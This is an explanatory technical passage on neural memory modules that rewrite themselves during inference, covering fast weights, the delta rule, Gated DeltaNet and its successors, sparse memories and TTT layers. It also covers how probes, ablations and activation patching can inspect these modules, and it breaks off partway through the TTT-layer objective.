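# Neural memory modules that update during inference, and how they can be inspected

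## What it means for a model to write to memory while it runs

A neural memory module is a part of a neural network that stores information about the input while the network runs. The store is usually a matrix, or the weights of a small network inside the larger one, and its numbers change as the model processes text. Researchers build these modules mainly to handle long inputs without needing more computing resources for each new token as the input grows. The modules also make a model harder to examine, because part of what determines the output forms during use and isn't in the file that the developers trained and tested.

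### Prediction, weights and perplexity

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Nearly all of the computation is multiplying vectors (lists of numbers) by matrices (tables of numbers) whose entries are the model's weights.

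Training sets the weights. The training program runs the model on existing text, checks how much probability each actual next token received, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised those probabilities. The quantity it pushes down is the loss. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, write it for a text of $T$ tokens as

$$L = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\log p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i),$$

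which is the average negative log probability of the correct next token. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 11 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among 11 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. One copy of the weights serves many conversations at once, so a change made for one user would affect everyone else. Learning also takes more computation than predicting, because the gradient calculation, which finds the direction to shift each weight, has to run backwards through all the layers. Finally, test results apply to the weights that were tested, which is a reason not to change them afterwards.

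Frozen weights are the same at token 10 as at token 10,000, so they cannot store information from a particular text. A model carries that information in its memory state, a general term for the numbers it passes from token to token and rewrites during inference (when the trained model is run).

### A growing list or a fixed-size state

In the transformer, the standard design for language models, attention layers store information about past tokens. For each token, the layer multiplies the token's current vector $x_t$ by three trained matrices to produce a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. The value is the content the layer stores for the token, the key is the address it stores that content under, and the query is the address it looks up to process the current token. The layer appends the key and value to a list called the KV cache, which therefore holds one entry per past token.

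The layer reads from the list by taking the dot product of the query with every stored key. This gives each key a score, which is large when the key and query vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the stored values. A layer usually runs several of these lookups, called heads, in parallel, each with its own keys, values and queries.

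The list gets large. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give its size as $2BTLHds$ bytes: two vectors (key and value) for each of $B$ sequences, $T$ tokens, $L$ layers and $H$ stored heads, with $d$ numbers per vector and $s$ bytes per number. In an invented but realistic model with 32 layers, 8 stored heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number, each token adds about 131 kilobytes, and a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 13 gigabytes. The model also has to go through the whole list for each new token.

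The alternative is a memory state whose size never changes. If the same model kept one 128 by 128 matrix of numbers per head instead of a list, the whole state would take about 8.4 megabytes at any text length, as much as the KV cache needs for 64 tokens. Information from any further tokens would have to share that space with what is already stored.

Tan and colleagues distinguish coverage, which is how much of the past can influence the memory, from addressability, which is whether a particular past token can still be selected separately. A fixed-size state can cover the entire text, but unlike a KV cache, it has no entry for token 512 that a later query or an inspector could pick out.

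Perplexity can show how much a model loses through compression. Later tokens should be easier to predict on average because more context precedes them, so perplexity should fall with position in the text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, plotted this for a transformer and for Mamba, then one of the most popular models with a fixed-size state, after giving both the same amount of training computation. The transformer's perplexity kept falling through all 32,000 tokens of context, while Mamba's stopped improving after about 16,000. This result covers only one fixed-size-state design at roughly 1.4 billion parameters, and newer designs were developed largely in response to it and similar results. Many developers now avoid choosing between attention and a fixed-size state by building hybrid models, which combine layers of both kinds. Tan and colleagues found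 growing use of these hybrids among the 59 model releases they catalogued up to September 2026.

### The simplest write and the simplest read

A matrix can serve as an address book. The simplest write adds the outer product of value and key, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of the value times the $j$-th number of the key. The simplest read multiplies the matrix by a query:

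$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t .$$

Here $W_t$ is the matrix memory after token $t$ and $y_t$ is the output. Only a write changes the memory. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) treats this additive rule as the basic member of the family. Practical versions first pass the keys and queries through a simple function, which doesn't affect the argument.

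A small case shows how it works, and it borrows its subject from an experiment that Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, ran on remembering where a car stands. Let the key for "car" be $(1,0)$ and the key for "bike" be $(0,1)$, and let the values for three parking slots be $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The car is in slot 2 and the bike in slot 1. After two writes to an empty matrix, the memory is

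$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query $(1,0)$ returns $(0,1,0)$, which is slot 2, and the query $(0,1)$ returns slot 1. One matrix stores both facts, and each query retrieves its fact without interference from the other.

These reads are free of interference because the two keys are at right angles. In general, a read returns $\sum_\tau v_\tau (k_\tau \cdot q)$, the sum of every value ever written, each weighted by how closely its key matches the query. If we add a van in slot 3, its key can't be at right angles to both of the others, because the keys have only two dimensions. If the van's key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, asking for the car now returns $(0,1,0.6)$, which is the car's value plus 0.6 times the van's. Keys of $d$ numbers allow only $d$ mutually perpendicular addresses, so the example model above would have 128 per head. Storing more keys than that makes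 some interference unavoidable.

The additive rule causes errors when an object moves, even if the memory has plenty of room. If the van is absent and the car moves from slot 2 to slot 3, the rule adds the new slot without removing the old one, so a read returns $(0,1,1)$. The delta rule fixes this by writing only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. Gated DeltaNet, a design in current use, builds on the delta rule.

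The additive rule is also closely related to attention. Without the softmax, attention computes $V_t(K_t^{\top}q_t)$, where the columns of $K_t$ and $V_t$ are all the stored keys and values. This equals $(V_tK_t^{\top})q_t$, and $V_tK_t^{\top}$ is the sum of outer products that the additive write builds up. So attention without softmax (one form of linear attention) and the matrix memory return the same outputs, although the first keeps a growing list of keys and values. Irie and Gershman conclude that the softmax is what makes the long list worth keeping, because it can single out one entry among very many. They also report that the plain linear version performs well below standard attention.

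### Slow weights, fast weights and two levels of learning

The matrix $W_t$ works like an ordinary weight matrix, in that the layer multiplies an input by it to produce an output. The only difference is that its numbers change while the model runs. A memory state that acts as the weights of a layer or small network, and that the model rewrites during inference, is therefore called fast weights. The three matrices that produce keys, values and queries are slow weights, which are set in training and fixed afterwards. Flattening $W_t$ into a long vector and calling it a hidden state would not change the arithmetic, and Sun and colleagues insist that theirs is a hidden state and not a parameter. The important point for an inspector is that the published model file does not contain these numbers.

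One can also derive each write as a single gradient step that lowers an inner loss, a small objective that depends only on the memory and the current token's key and value. For the additive rule, the inner loss is $-v_t^{\top}Wk_t$, and a step of size one adds $v_tk_t^{\top}$, as before. This loss has no minimum, so writing the same fact five times makes the stored value five times as large. The squared error $\tfrac12\lVert v_t - Wk_t\rVert^2$ reaches its minimum when the memory returns the right value, and a gradient step on it gives the delta rule. Designs that start from an inner loss and use gradient steps on it to change weights during inference are usually called test-time training (TTT).

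Outer training adjusts the slow weights by ordinary training on next-token prediction. Suppose a text mentions the parking slot, and 500 tokens later the model has to recall it to predict the next word but gives the correct word a low probability. The gradient then runs back through the read, the matrix and the write to the slow weights that computed the key and value for the parking slot. Over many texts, this shapes what the model writes and under which keys. Once outer training ends, the procedure for writing is fixed, along with everything else in the model file, and only the memory's contents still change.

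Next-token prediction may be a weak way to train a model to write to memory, because a text can run for thousands of tokens without requiring an early fact, and then nothing in the loss rewards keeping it. Kim and Kothari tested a remedy on two small open models, LaCT (760 million parameters), whose memory is a small nonlinear network, and DeltaNet (1.3 billion), whose memory is a matrix. Without changing the update rule, they continued the outer training on text from simulated adventure games and added questions about facts that had appeared at least 4,096 tokens and 16 game-world changes earlier. On BABILong, a benchmark that buries short reasoning problems in long distracting text, LaCT scored 31.1%, compared with 25.6% after training on the same game text without questions. DeltaNet went from 21.2% to 22.5%, a gain whose uncertainty interval includes zero. Kim and Kothari do not claim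 that the delay made the difference, since practice at answering questions could account for part of the gain. The results are consistent with the idea that slow weights determine what a memory is useful for, but they do not show whether the models improved at writing to memory or at reading from it.

A fast memory needs a starting value. Irie and Gershman set the matrix to zero at the beginning of a sequence, and Sun and colleagues also consider a starting value learned in outer training. The memory is normally reset to its starting value when a new sequence begins, so what the model wrote in one conversation is gone in the next. The software around the model has to do this, because the write equation doesn't include a reset. In another of his 1991 experiments, Schmidhuber deliberately left out the reset and noted that traces of earlier episodes could then disturb later ones. Some recent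 designs (Hope, Sleep and Mela) deliberately keep part of the information by moving it from a quickly changing memory into weights that change more slowly, which is called consolidation.

### Where the idea came from

Fast weights are older than the transformer. In *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, Schmidhuber (1992) described a network that learns to make rapid changes to the weights of another, and argued that a single weight might be enough to store a piece of information over time. In the 1991 car experiment, the whole memory consisted of three such weights. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) added a matrix of decaying outer products to a recurrent network and showed that reading it amounts to attending to past states, with recent ones counting more. On a task of recalling which digit had followed a given letter, their network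 with 20 units had an error rate of 1.8%, compared with 60.8% for an LSTM (the standard recurrent network of the time) of the same size. With 100 units, neither made any errors. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag and colleagues (2021) proved that linear attention is formally equivalent to the fast-weight controllers of the early 1990s, and inferred a limit on how much such a memory can hold from this equivalence.

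### What an inspector can ask of a memory

An inspector with a copy of a memory state can ask what it contains, which of its contents the model uses, and how the memory reached that state. These questions need different methods, and the answer to one is not reliable evidence about the others.

The usual way to inspect the memory's contents is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input (such as which slot the car is in) from the model's internal numbers alone. If the probe succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on, the information is present in a form a simple classifier can extract, though the model may not use it.

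Showing that the model uses what is in its memory requires an intervention. In an ablation, the inspector removes or zeroes part of the model or its state and measures how the output changes. In activation patching, the inspector replaces some of the internal numbers in one run with the corresponding numbers from a run on a different input, and checks whether the output shifts towards what that other input would have produced. For example, suppose one text puts the car in slot 3 and another puts it in slot 2. If the inspector copies the matrix from the first run into the second and the model then answers "slot 3", the answer came through the matrix.

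A memory's history is the hardest of these to recover from its stored numbers. Addition does not depend on order, so two texts that produce the same keys and values in a different order leave the same additive matrix. A log of every key and value makes the history much easier to recover, and under the additive rule an inspector could use it to subtract one write exactly. Traces of that write would remain in the layers above, because their keys and values depend on what the lower layer returned.

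An inspector can also question the model directly, but processing the question's tokens writes to the memory being inspected. Kim and Kothari handled this during training by asking each question in a separate branch of the run and discarding the branch after scoring the answer. An inspector can do the same by saving the state before asking and restoring it afterward.

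## Gated DeltaNet: a memory matrix corrected at every token

Gated DeltaNet is a memory layer that several current open models use in place of most of their attention layers. It keeps one matrix per head, corrects it with the delta rule, and can also shrink the old contents a little at every token so that they fade. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) combines the delta rule from DeltaNet, which cannot fade its memory, with the fading used in Mamba2. Mamba2 adds new content to its memory without correcting what is already there.

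### The delta rule as one gradient step

The derivation starts from an inner loss for a single token,

$$\ell_t(W)=\tfrac12\lVert Wk_t-v_t\rVert^2,$$

which is half the squared distance between what the memory returns for the key and what it should return. Raising the entry of $W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ changes only the $i$-th output, in proportion to the $j$-th number of the key. The slope of the loss for that entry is therefore the error in output $i$ times the $j$-th number of the key. Together these slopes form the matrix $(Wk_t-v_t)k_t^{\top}$, and a step of size $\beta_t$ in the opposite direction gives the delta rule:

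$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The loss is simple enough that its gradient has this closed form, so the layer can compute the update with one read, one subtraction and one outer product, without a backward pass.

The step size $\beta_t$ is the write strength. Its effect is easiest to see by reading the memory at the same key straight after the write:

$$W_tk_t=W_{t-1}k_t+\beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t).$$

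Gated DeltaNet scales every key to length 1, so the memory now returns a mixture of $1-\beta_t$ parts old value and $\beta_t$ parts new value. A write strength of $\beta_t=1$ replaces the old value with the new one, and $\beta_t=0$ changes nothing. Without this scaling, a key of length 2 and a write strength of 1 would make the correction four times too large, leaving an error three times as large as before with the opposite sign.

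The layer uses slow weights to compute $\beta_t$ from the token's current vector and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Outer training can therefore teach a head to write strongly at a name or a number and hardly at all at a comma. Yang and colleagues trace the rule to work that Widrow and others published in 1960, and Schlag and colleagues brought it to linear transformers in 2021.

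### The decay gate

The delta rule only changes what the memory returns for keys that overlap the current one. When a document ends and an unrelated one begins, the old facts stay in the matrix until new keys happen to hit them. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is why DeltaNet did only moderately well on real text. Mamba2 has the opposite weakness. It multiplies the whole matrix by a factor before each write, which clears old material quickly, but it can't forget one fact without forgetting all the others to the same degree. Gated DeltaNet uses both operations:

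$$W_t=\alpha_tW_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\alpha_tW_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The decay gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the old memory to $\alpha_tW_{t-1}$, and $\alpha_tW_{t-1}k_t$ is what this decayed memory returns for the new key. Subtracting that from $v_t$ gives the error, and multiplying by the last factor stores a share $\beta_t$ of the error under the key. When $\alpha_t=1$, the formula is the plain delta rule. As $\alpha_t$ approaches 0, the old memory is erased and only the newest write remains.

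Small departures of the gate from 1 compound quickly. If the gate stays at 0.99, a stored value halves in 69 tokens, and at 0.999 it halves in 693. To keep about a third of a value after 10,000 tokens, a head needs a constant gate of roughly 0.9999.

Both gates are single numbers per head, computed from the token's current vector and not from the matrix. This makes parallel training possible, but it also means that a full memory can't directly cause a head to fade it. Fullness can affect the gates only if reads in lower layers have already left some sign of it in the token's vector.

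Yang and colleagues evaluated the combination on needle tests from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. In each test, the model must retrieve the value from one key-value pair hidden in filler text. The models all had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens.

| Percentage of values recalled | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
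| Pass-key in repeated filler, 8K tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in essays, 4K tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier in essays, 2K tokens | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |

DeltaNet does best when the surrounding text is repeated filler, because there is almost nothing else worth storing and fading can only lose the needle. Essays contain many details that might matter later, and DeltaNet loses the needle among them because it has no way to clear them out. The combined rule does well in both cases, although Gated DeltaNet found the number only 29.6% of the time in 8K tokens of essays, twice the training length. Its lead over Mamba2 also shrank on questions about real documents, where it averaged 30.6%, compared with 29.8% for Mamba2 and 37.0% for a transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to small models repeating themselves, an error that has little to do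 with the update rule.

### Two keys that overlap

A small example shows what the rule does and doesn't protect. Each value is a single number and each key is a pair of numbers, so the whole memory is also a pair. The write strength is 1. The model stores 10 at key $(1,0)$ and then 5 at key $(0.6,0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6.

The additive rule gives $10\cdot(1,0)+5\cdot(0.6,0.8)=(13,4)$. Reading the two keys returns 13 and 11, and both answers are wrong.

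Under the delta rule, the memory is $(10,0)$ after the first write. Before the second write, a read at the second key returns 6 because the two keys overlap, so the error is $5-6=-1$. Adding $-1\cdot(0.6,0.8)$ to the memory gives $(9.4,-0.8)$. A read at the second key now returns exactly 5, and a read at the first returns 9.4.

If the decay gate is 0.9 just before the second write, the memory shrinks to $(9,0)$. The second key then returns 5.4, so the correction is $-0.4$ and the memory becomes $(8.76,-0.32)$. The second key still returns 5 because the correction is made after the decay and compensates for it. The value returned by the first key drops to 8.76, with 1 lost to the decay and 0.24 to the overlap between the keys.

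If the text then changes the first value to 20, with no further decay, the correction is 11.24 and the memory becomes $(20,-0.32)$. Reading with the first key now gives 20, as it should, but reading with the second gives about 11.7 instead of 5, though no token has mentioned the second fact again. In general, a write to key $k$ changes the read at any query $q$ by the correction times $k\cdot q$, here $11.24\times0.6$. The further a new value is from the one the memory returned for $k$, the more the write disturbs reads at keys that overlap with $k$.

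Unlike under the additive rule, the final memory now depends on the order of the writes. Storing the 5 first and the 10 second, without decay, gives $(10,4)$ instead of $(9.4,-0.8)$. The final memory is still a sum with one term for each stored value, but later writes alter the earlier terms. In the original order, the 10 contributes $(6.4,-4.8)$ and the 5 contributes $(3,4)$. An inspector with a log of the keys, values and gates can calculate these terms exactly, using the unrolled form of the update that Yang and colleagues derive. The terms can't be recovered from the matrix alone, because infinitely many pairs add up to $(9.4,-0.8)$.

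### Interference and capacity

The wrong reads in the example occur even though one memory, $(10,-1.25)$, would return both 10 and 5 exactly. The delta rule misses it because each step fits only the current token, regardless of how the change affects what the memory returns for other keys. If the text kept alternating between the two facts, the error at the first key would fall from 0.6 to 0.216, and each further round would multiply it by 0.36 again. Yang and colleagues mention an alternative, the Mesa layer, whose inner loss adds up the errors over all past tokens. In this example, the minimum of that loss is $(10,-1.25)$.

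This memory generally can't store a third key's value exactly. To return 10 and 5 correctly, it must be $(10,-1.25)$, so it returns $-1.25$ for the key $(0,1)$ whatever value the text gives. With keys of $d$ numbers, a head can store at most $d$ unrelated values exactly, and only if no key is a weighted sum of the others. A model can sometimes handle more than $d$ facts, because a read only has to be accurate enough to pick out the right token. It can also make mistakes with far fewer if two important keys point in nearly the same direction.

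*Constant-Memory Recall* (Larson, 2026) tested how many pairs a small trained model can recall. The model was a two-layer DeltaNet variant with 14 million parameters and one 64 by 64 matrix per layer, and each test sequence introduced 32 new pairs. The model chose the right answer from the 32 possible ones 99.95% of the time, and it stayed almost as accurate when filler stretched the text to about 1,800 tokens. Larson had mixed a fixed random vector for each token into its key, which probably helped to keep the keys distinct. Setting the first layer's matrix to zero just before the question reduced accuracy to chance or below, so the answers depended on that matrix. A run with 48 pairs stayed at chance, but it had only a quarter of the training, so it doesn't show where the limit lies.

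Gated DeltaNet's memory also has a limit that no arrangement of keys can overcome. In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) analysed a task in which the model reads $n$ bits and only then learns which one to report, combined with whether the whole string has an odd or even number of ones. Steifer proved that a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers and fixed-precision numbers needs at least $n-1$ bits of memory state, because the state has to distinguish nearly all possible strings before the question arrives. Writing out intermediate steps afterwards can't recover information that the state didn't keep. One Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can solve the task directly. The Gated DeltaNet layer tracks whether the number of ones is odd or even, and the attention layers look up the requested bit. Random bits are the worst case, and ordinary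 text needs much less storage per token, but the proof gives a clear reason to combine the two kinds of layer.

### The layer in released models

Qwen3.5, Alibaba's family of open models, places three Gated DeltaNet layers before each attention layer throughout the model. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) reports that the versions with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters have 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers, and those with 4 and 9 billion have 24 and 8. A fact from early in the text can therefore reach the answer through a Gated DeltaNet layer's memory matrix, an attention layer's KV cache, or both, so finding it in one doesn't rule out the other.

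The layer around the matrix also matters for inspection. Before the write, a short convolution mixes each token's key, value and query with those of the few tokens before it, so each key represents a short stretch of text. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes how the layer has to carry the convolution's recent inputs forward along with the matrix, so a complete copy of the memory state includes both. After the read, an output gate scales each number in the result. A probe can therefore find a fact in a head's memory even when the gate keeps that fact from having any effect.

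Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, presented a model whose memory layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), refines the decay. It has a separate decay factor for each of the key's numbers, or channels, where Gated DeltaNet has one factor for the whole head. In the notation of Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, slightly adapted, the update is

$$W_t=W_{t-1}D_t+\beta_t\,(v_t-W_{t-1}D_tk_t)\,k_t^{\top},$$

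where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of decay factors. If all the factors are equal, this is Gated DeltaNet. Applying the factors 1 and 0.5 to the memory $(9.4,-0.8)$ gives $(9.4,-0.4)$. The first key still returns 9.4, since it makes no use of the second channel, while the second key moves from 5 to 5.32. A head can therefore forget one topic and keep another, provided outer training has taught it to put their keys in different channels.

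Later models still use this layer. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes Kimi K3 as the same combination of KDA and a compressed form of attention, with one new component elsewhere in the model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers have a fixed-size state. The developers of another open model compared KDA with Gated DeltaNet before choosing, as described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). In their tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

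The finer gates depend a good deal on their initial values. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) notes that a KDA memory at first retains mostly recent tokens, so a model has to learn to remember for longer. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes an attempt to convert 21 of the 28 attention layers in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to KDA. When the gates started close to full retention, the values in the memory state exploded, and when they started close to full forgetting, the model predicted text worse than uniform guessing.

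### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In both Gated DeltaNet and KDA, the write strength $\beta_t$ does two jobs. It sets how much of the old value the layer removes and how much of the new value it stores. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, which appeared in May 2026, gave each job its own gate. The erase gate $b_t$ has one number per key channel, and the write gate $w_t$ has one per value channel:

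$$W_t=\tilde W_t+\bigl(w_t\odot v_t-\tilde W_t(b_t\odot k_t)\bigr)k_t^{\top},\qquad \tilde W_t=W_{t-1}D_t .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If every entry of both gates equals $\beta_t$, the result is KDA. With the erase gate fully open and the write gate closed, the layer deletes what the memory returns for a key and stores nothing. A single $\beta_t$ can do this only when the new value is zero. Deletion can also change what other keys return. Erasing the second key from $(9.4,-0.8)$ leaves $(6.4,-4.8)$, which returns 0 for that key but only 6.4 for the first.

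Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the competing designs with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with the same recipe and the same size of memory state. These are the results for the models without attention:

| | Gated DeltaNet | KDA | Gated DeltaNet-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 16.40 | 16.81 | 15.90 |
| Average on commonsense tasks (%) | 52.07 | 52.28 | 53.11 |
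| Average on real-document retrieval (%) | 28.09 | 28.67 | 29.88 |
| One key among several, 4K tokens (%) | 27.8 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Identifier in essays, 2K tokens (%) | 54.2 | 63.2 | 89.8 |
| Identifier in essays, 4K tokens (%) | 60.6 | 26.2 | 31.8 |

The new design's averages are about a point higher, and its needle-test scores are much higher, with one large exception in the last row. I would not read much into any single needle score, whichever design scored higher.

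Yang and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet with nominally the same recipe in 2024. Their model scored 84.2% and 27.6% on the two identifier tests, while this one scored 54.2% and 60.6%. Two training runs of the same design can therefore differ by 30 points or more, which is as large as most of the gaps in the table.

An ablation in the same paper tests the delta rule itself and gives better evidence. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a version with the same gates, parameters and state size that adds its values without first subtracting what the memory returns. Its average commonsense score fell slightly, from 53.11% to 52.58%, but it lost 7.6, 17.7 and 6.9 points on three needle tests. Subtracting the old value seems to matter mainly when many stored items compete, as the two-key example suggests. Of the two new gates, the erase gate accounts for most of the improvement.

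The gain also held up in a larger test of hybrid models with 31.6 billion parameters (3.2 billion active per token), trained on 300 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.67%, compared with 61.25% for KDA and 60.14% for Mamba2. That test didn't include the original Gated DeltaNet. In an outside comparison, however, Cerruti and colleagues trained all four delta-rule designs with 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, and KDA reached the lowest loss. Their models were much smaller, and loss is a poor measure of retrieval, so both results can be right.

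### A much larger memory, written sparsely

Better gates make better use of a matrix but don't enlarge it. Enlarging it adds a lot of computation, because Gated DeltaNet decays and corrects every entry at every token. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's research laboratory, avoids this by changing only a few entries at a time.

Their memory is a table of slots, each holding a vector the size of a value. The layer splits the key into two halves and scores each slot by adding one number from each half. With 240 numbers in each half, it can address 57,600 slots, the number per head in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The layer picks the 64 slots with the highest scores and turns the scores into weights. It then applies the gated delta rule to those slots alone, shrinking them, reading their weighted sum, and spreading the correction over them. The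 layer uses the query in the same way to select 64 slots to read.

A slot that no token selects keeps its contents exactly, however long the text is, whereas in Gated DeltaNet any token with a low decay gate fades everything in the head. A log of which tokens selected a slot could therefore help an inspector narrow down where the slot's contents came from.

Cabannes and colleagues compared the two designs inside otherwise identical hybrids, in which most layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens and every fourth layer handles long-range information. They matched the computation per token and the number of parameters, not counting the memory. The state grew from 614,000 numbers to 553 million in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and from 2.2 million to nearly 8 billion in the 8-billion-parameter model. After further training on long texts, the smaller model's average RULER score over lengths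 from 4,000 to 131,000 tokens rose from 20.1% to 31.4%, close to the 32.6% of full attention. The larger model's average rose from 34.3% to 50.3%, compared with 61.3% for full attention. Each training step took 16% longer at the larger size.

The match in parameters leaves something out. Outer training also learns the starting contents of the sparse memory, so the larger model comes with almost 8 billion additional trained numbers. Cabannes and colleagues separated this effect from that of size in the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

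| Design | Starting memory | RULER average (%) | Short-text average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | zero | 20.1 | 37.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | learned | 20.6 | 38.0 |
| Sparse Delta Memory | zero | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Sparse Delta Memory | learned | 31.4 | 38.5 |

Most of the improvement on long texts comes from the larger memory. The small improvement on short texts appears only when the memory's starting contents are learned. Learned starting contents also make the memory harder to inspect, because a fact found there may come from training rather than the current text. An inspector would have to compare the memory with its starting value to tell the difference.

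Enlarging the memory helps more in some cases than in others. In a 0.8-billion-parameter model, the smallest sparse memory, with 42 million numbers, raised the RULER average from 16.0% to 20.2%, and the largest reached only 21.5%. On one of the hardest tests, which hides the needle among many similar key-value pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 1.0% to 4.7%, while full attention scored 58.0%. Cabannes and colleagues traced this failure to both of the limits in the two-key example. Making the keys as distinct as possible without changing the memory's size raised accuracy about tenfold, so much of the problem was interference. Larger memories still did better when the keys were held fixed, so part of the problem was a shortage of room.

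## TTT layers: a small network trained inside the forward pass

Gated DeltaNet gets its write rule from one gradient step on a squared error, which reduces to a short formula because the memory is a matrix. The same method works when the memory is any small model that can take a gradient step. Sun and colleagues built such layers in 2024 and called them TTT layers. They tested TTT-Linear, whose memory is a matrix, and TTT-MLP, whose memory is a two-layer network.

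Researchers disagree about what such a memory does. The usual description is that the small model memorizes key-value pairs from the text and that queries later retrieve them. In February 2026, a group at NVIDIA argued that this description is wrong, and an October 2026 paper disputes part of their evidence.

### How the small model writes and reads

The layer computes a key, a value and a query for each token, as in the earlier designs. It runs the small model on the key, compares the result with the value, and takes one gradient step on the small model's weights to reduce the difference. It then runs the updated model on the query to produce its output.

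In TTT-MLP, the first matrix $A$ turns the key into a hidden vector four times as long, and the second matrix $B$ turns that back into a vector of the original length:

$$h=\mathrm{GELU}(Ak_t),\qquad z=Bh .$$

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. If $g$ is the slope of the inner loss with respect to $z$, a write with step size $\eta_t$ changes the two matrices by

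$$\Delta B=-\eta_t\,g\,h^{\top},\qquad \Delta A=-\eta_t\,\bigl[(B^{\top}g)\odot \mathrm{GELU}'(Ak_t)\bigr]k_t^{\top}.$$

Together, the two matrices contain eight times as many numbers as TTT-Linear's single matrix for keys of the same length. They can also represent more kinds of relationship. If a matrix memory returns slot 2 for "car" and slot 1 for "bike", it has to return the sum of those outputs when given the sum of the two keys, whereas a network with a nonlinear step can return something unrelated.

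In a matrix memory, writing to one key doesn't change reads at keys orthogonal to it. TTT-MLP's extra flexibility removes this protection. The change in $B$ affects a read at query $q$ in proportion to the overlap between the hidden vectors of $k_t$ and $q$, which can be large even when $k_t$ and $q$ are orthogonal. An inspector therefore can't tell from the keys alone which stored items a write has disturbed.

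Sun and colleagues compute a learned step size from the token's current vector as $\eta_t=\eta_{\text{base}}\,\sigma(\theta\cdot x_t)$, where $\theta$ is a trained vector, $\sigma$ maps the dot product to a value between 0 and 1, and $\eta_{\text{base}}$ is 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP. Outer training also sets the small model's starting weights, which are the same for every text.

Outer training has to differentiate through these gradient steps, so it computes gradients of gradients. The inner loss is only a means of improving next-token prediction, and reducing it below the level it reached during outer training does not necessarily help the model.

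### The released objective

The version that Sun and colleagues released differs from the plain squared error in two ways, both meant to keep the writes stable. The small model adds its input to its output (a residual connection), and it normalizes the result first with LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a vector's numbers, divides by their spread, and then applies a trained gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ to each number:

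$$y=\gamma\odot\hat z+\beta,\qquad \hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{s}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the numbers in $z$, and $s$ is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to the variance to prevent division by zero. The whole small model returns $k_t+y$. Its squared distance from $v_t$ is the same as the squared distance of $y$ from $v_t-k_t$, so the objective in the code is

$$\ell=\tfrac12\lVert y-(v_t-k_t)\rVert^2 .$$

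The target is the value minus the key because the residual connection already supplies the key.

Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, worked out what the LayerNorm does to the write. Adding a constant to every number in $z$, or stretching $z$ about its mean, leaves $\hat z$ unchanged. The gradient therefore can't contain either kind of change, and the formula for it removes both:

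$$g=\frac1s\,P\,\bigl[\gamma\odot\bigl(y-(v_t-k_t)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The matrix $P$ subtracts the mean and then the component along $\hat z$. At the start of outer training, every gain is 1 and every offset is 0, so the prediction $y$ equals $\hat z$ and $P$ removes it, except for a small remnant from the tiny constant, leaving only the target term. Although the loss is a squared error, this write therefore lacks the delta rule's correction, which subtracts what the memory already returns.

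For example, suppose that $z=(1,-1,1,-1)$ and the target is $(2,-2,2,-2)$. The prediction is half as long as the target and the loss is 2, but the gradient is zero because the whole error points along $\hat z$.

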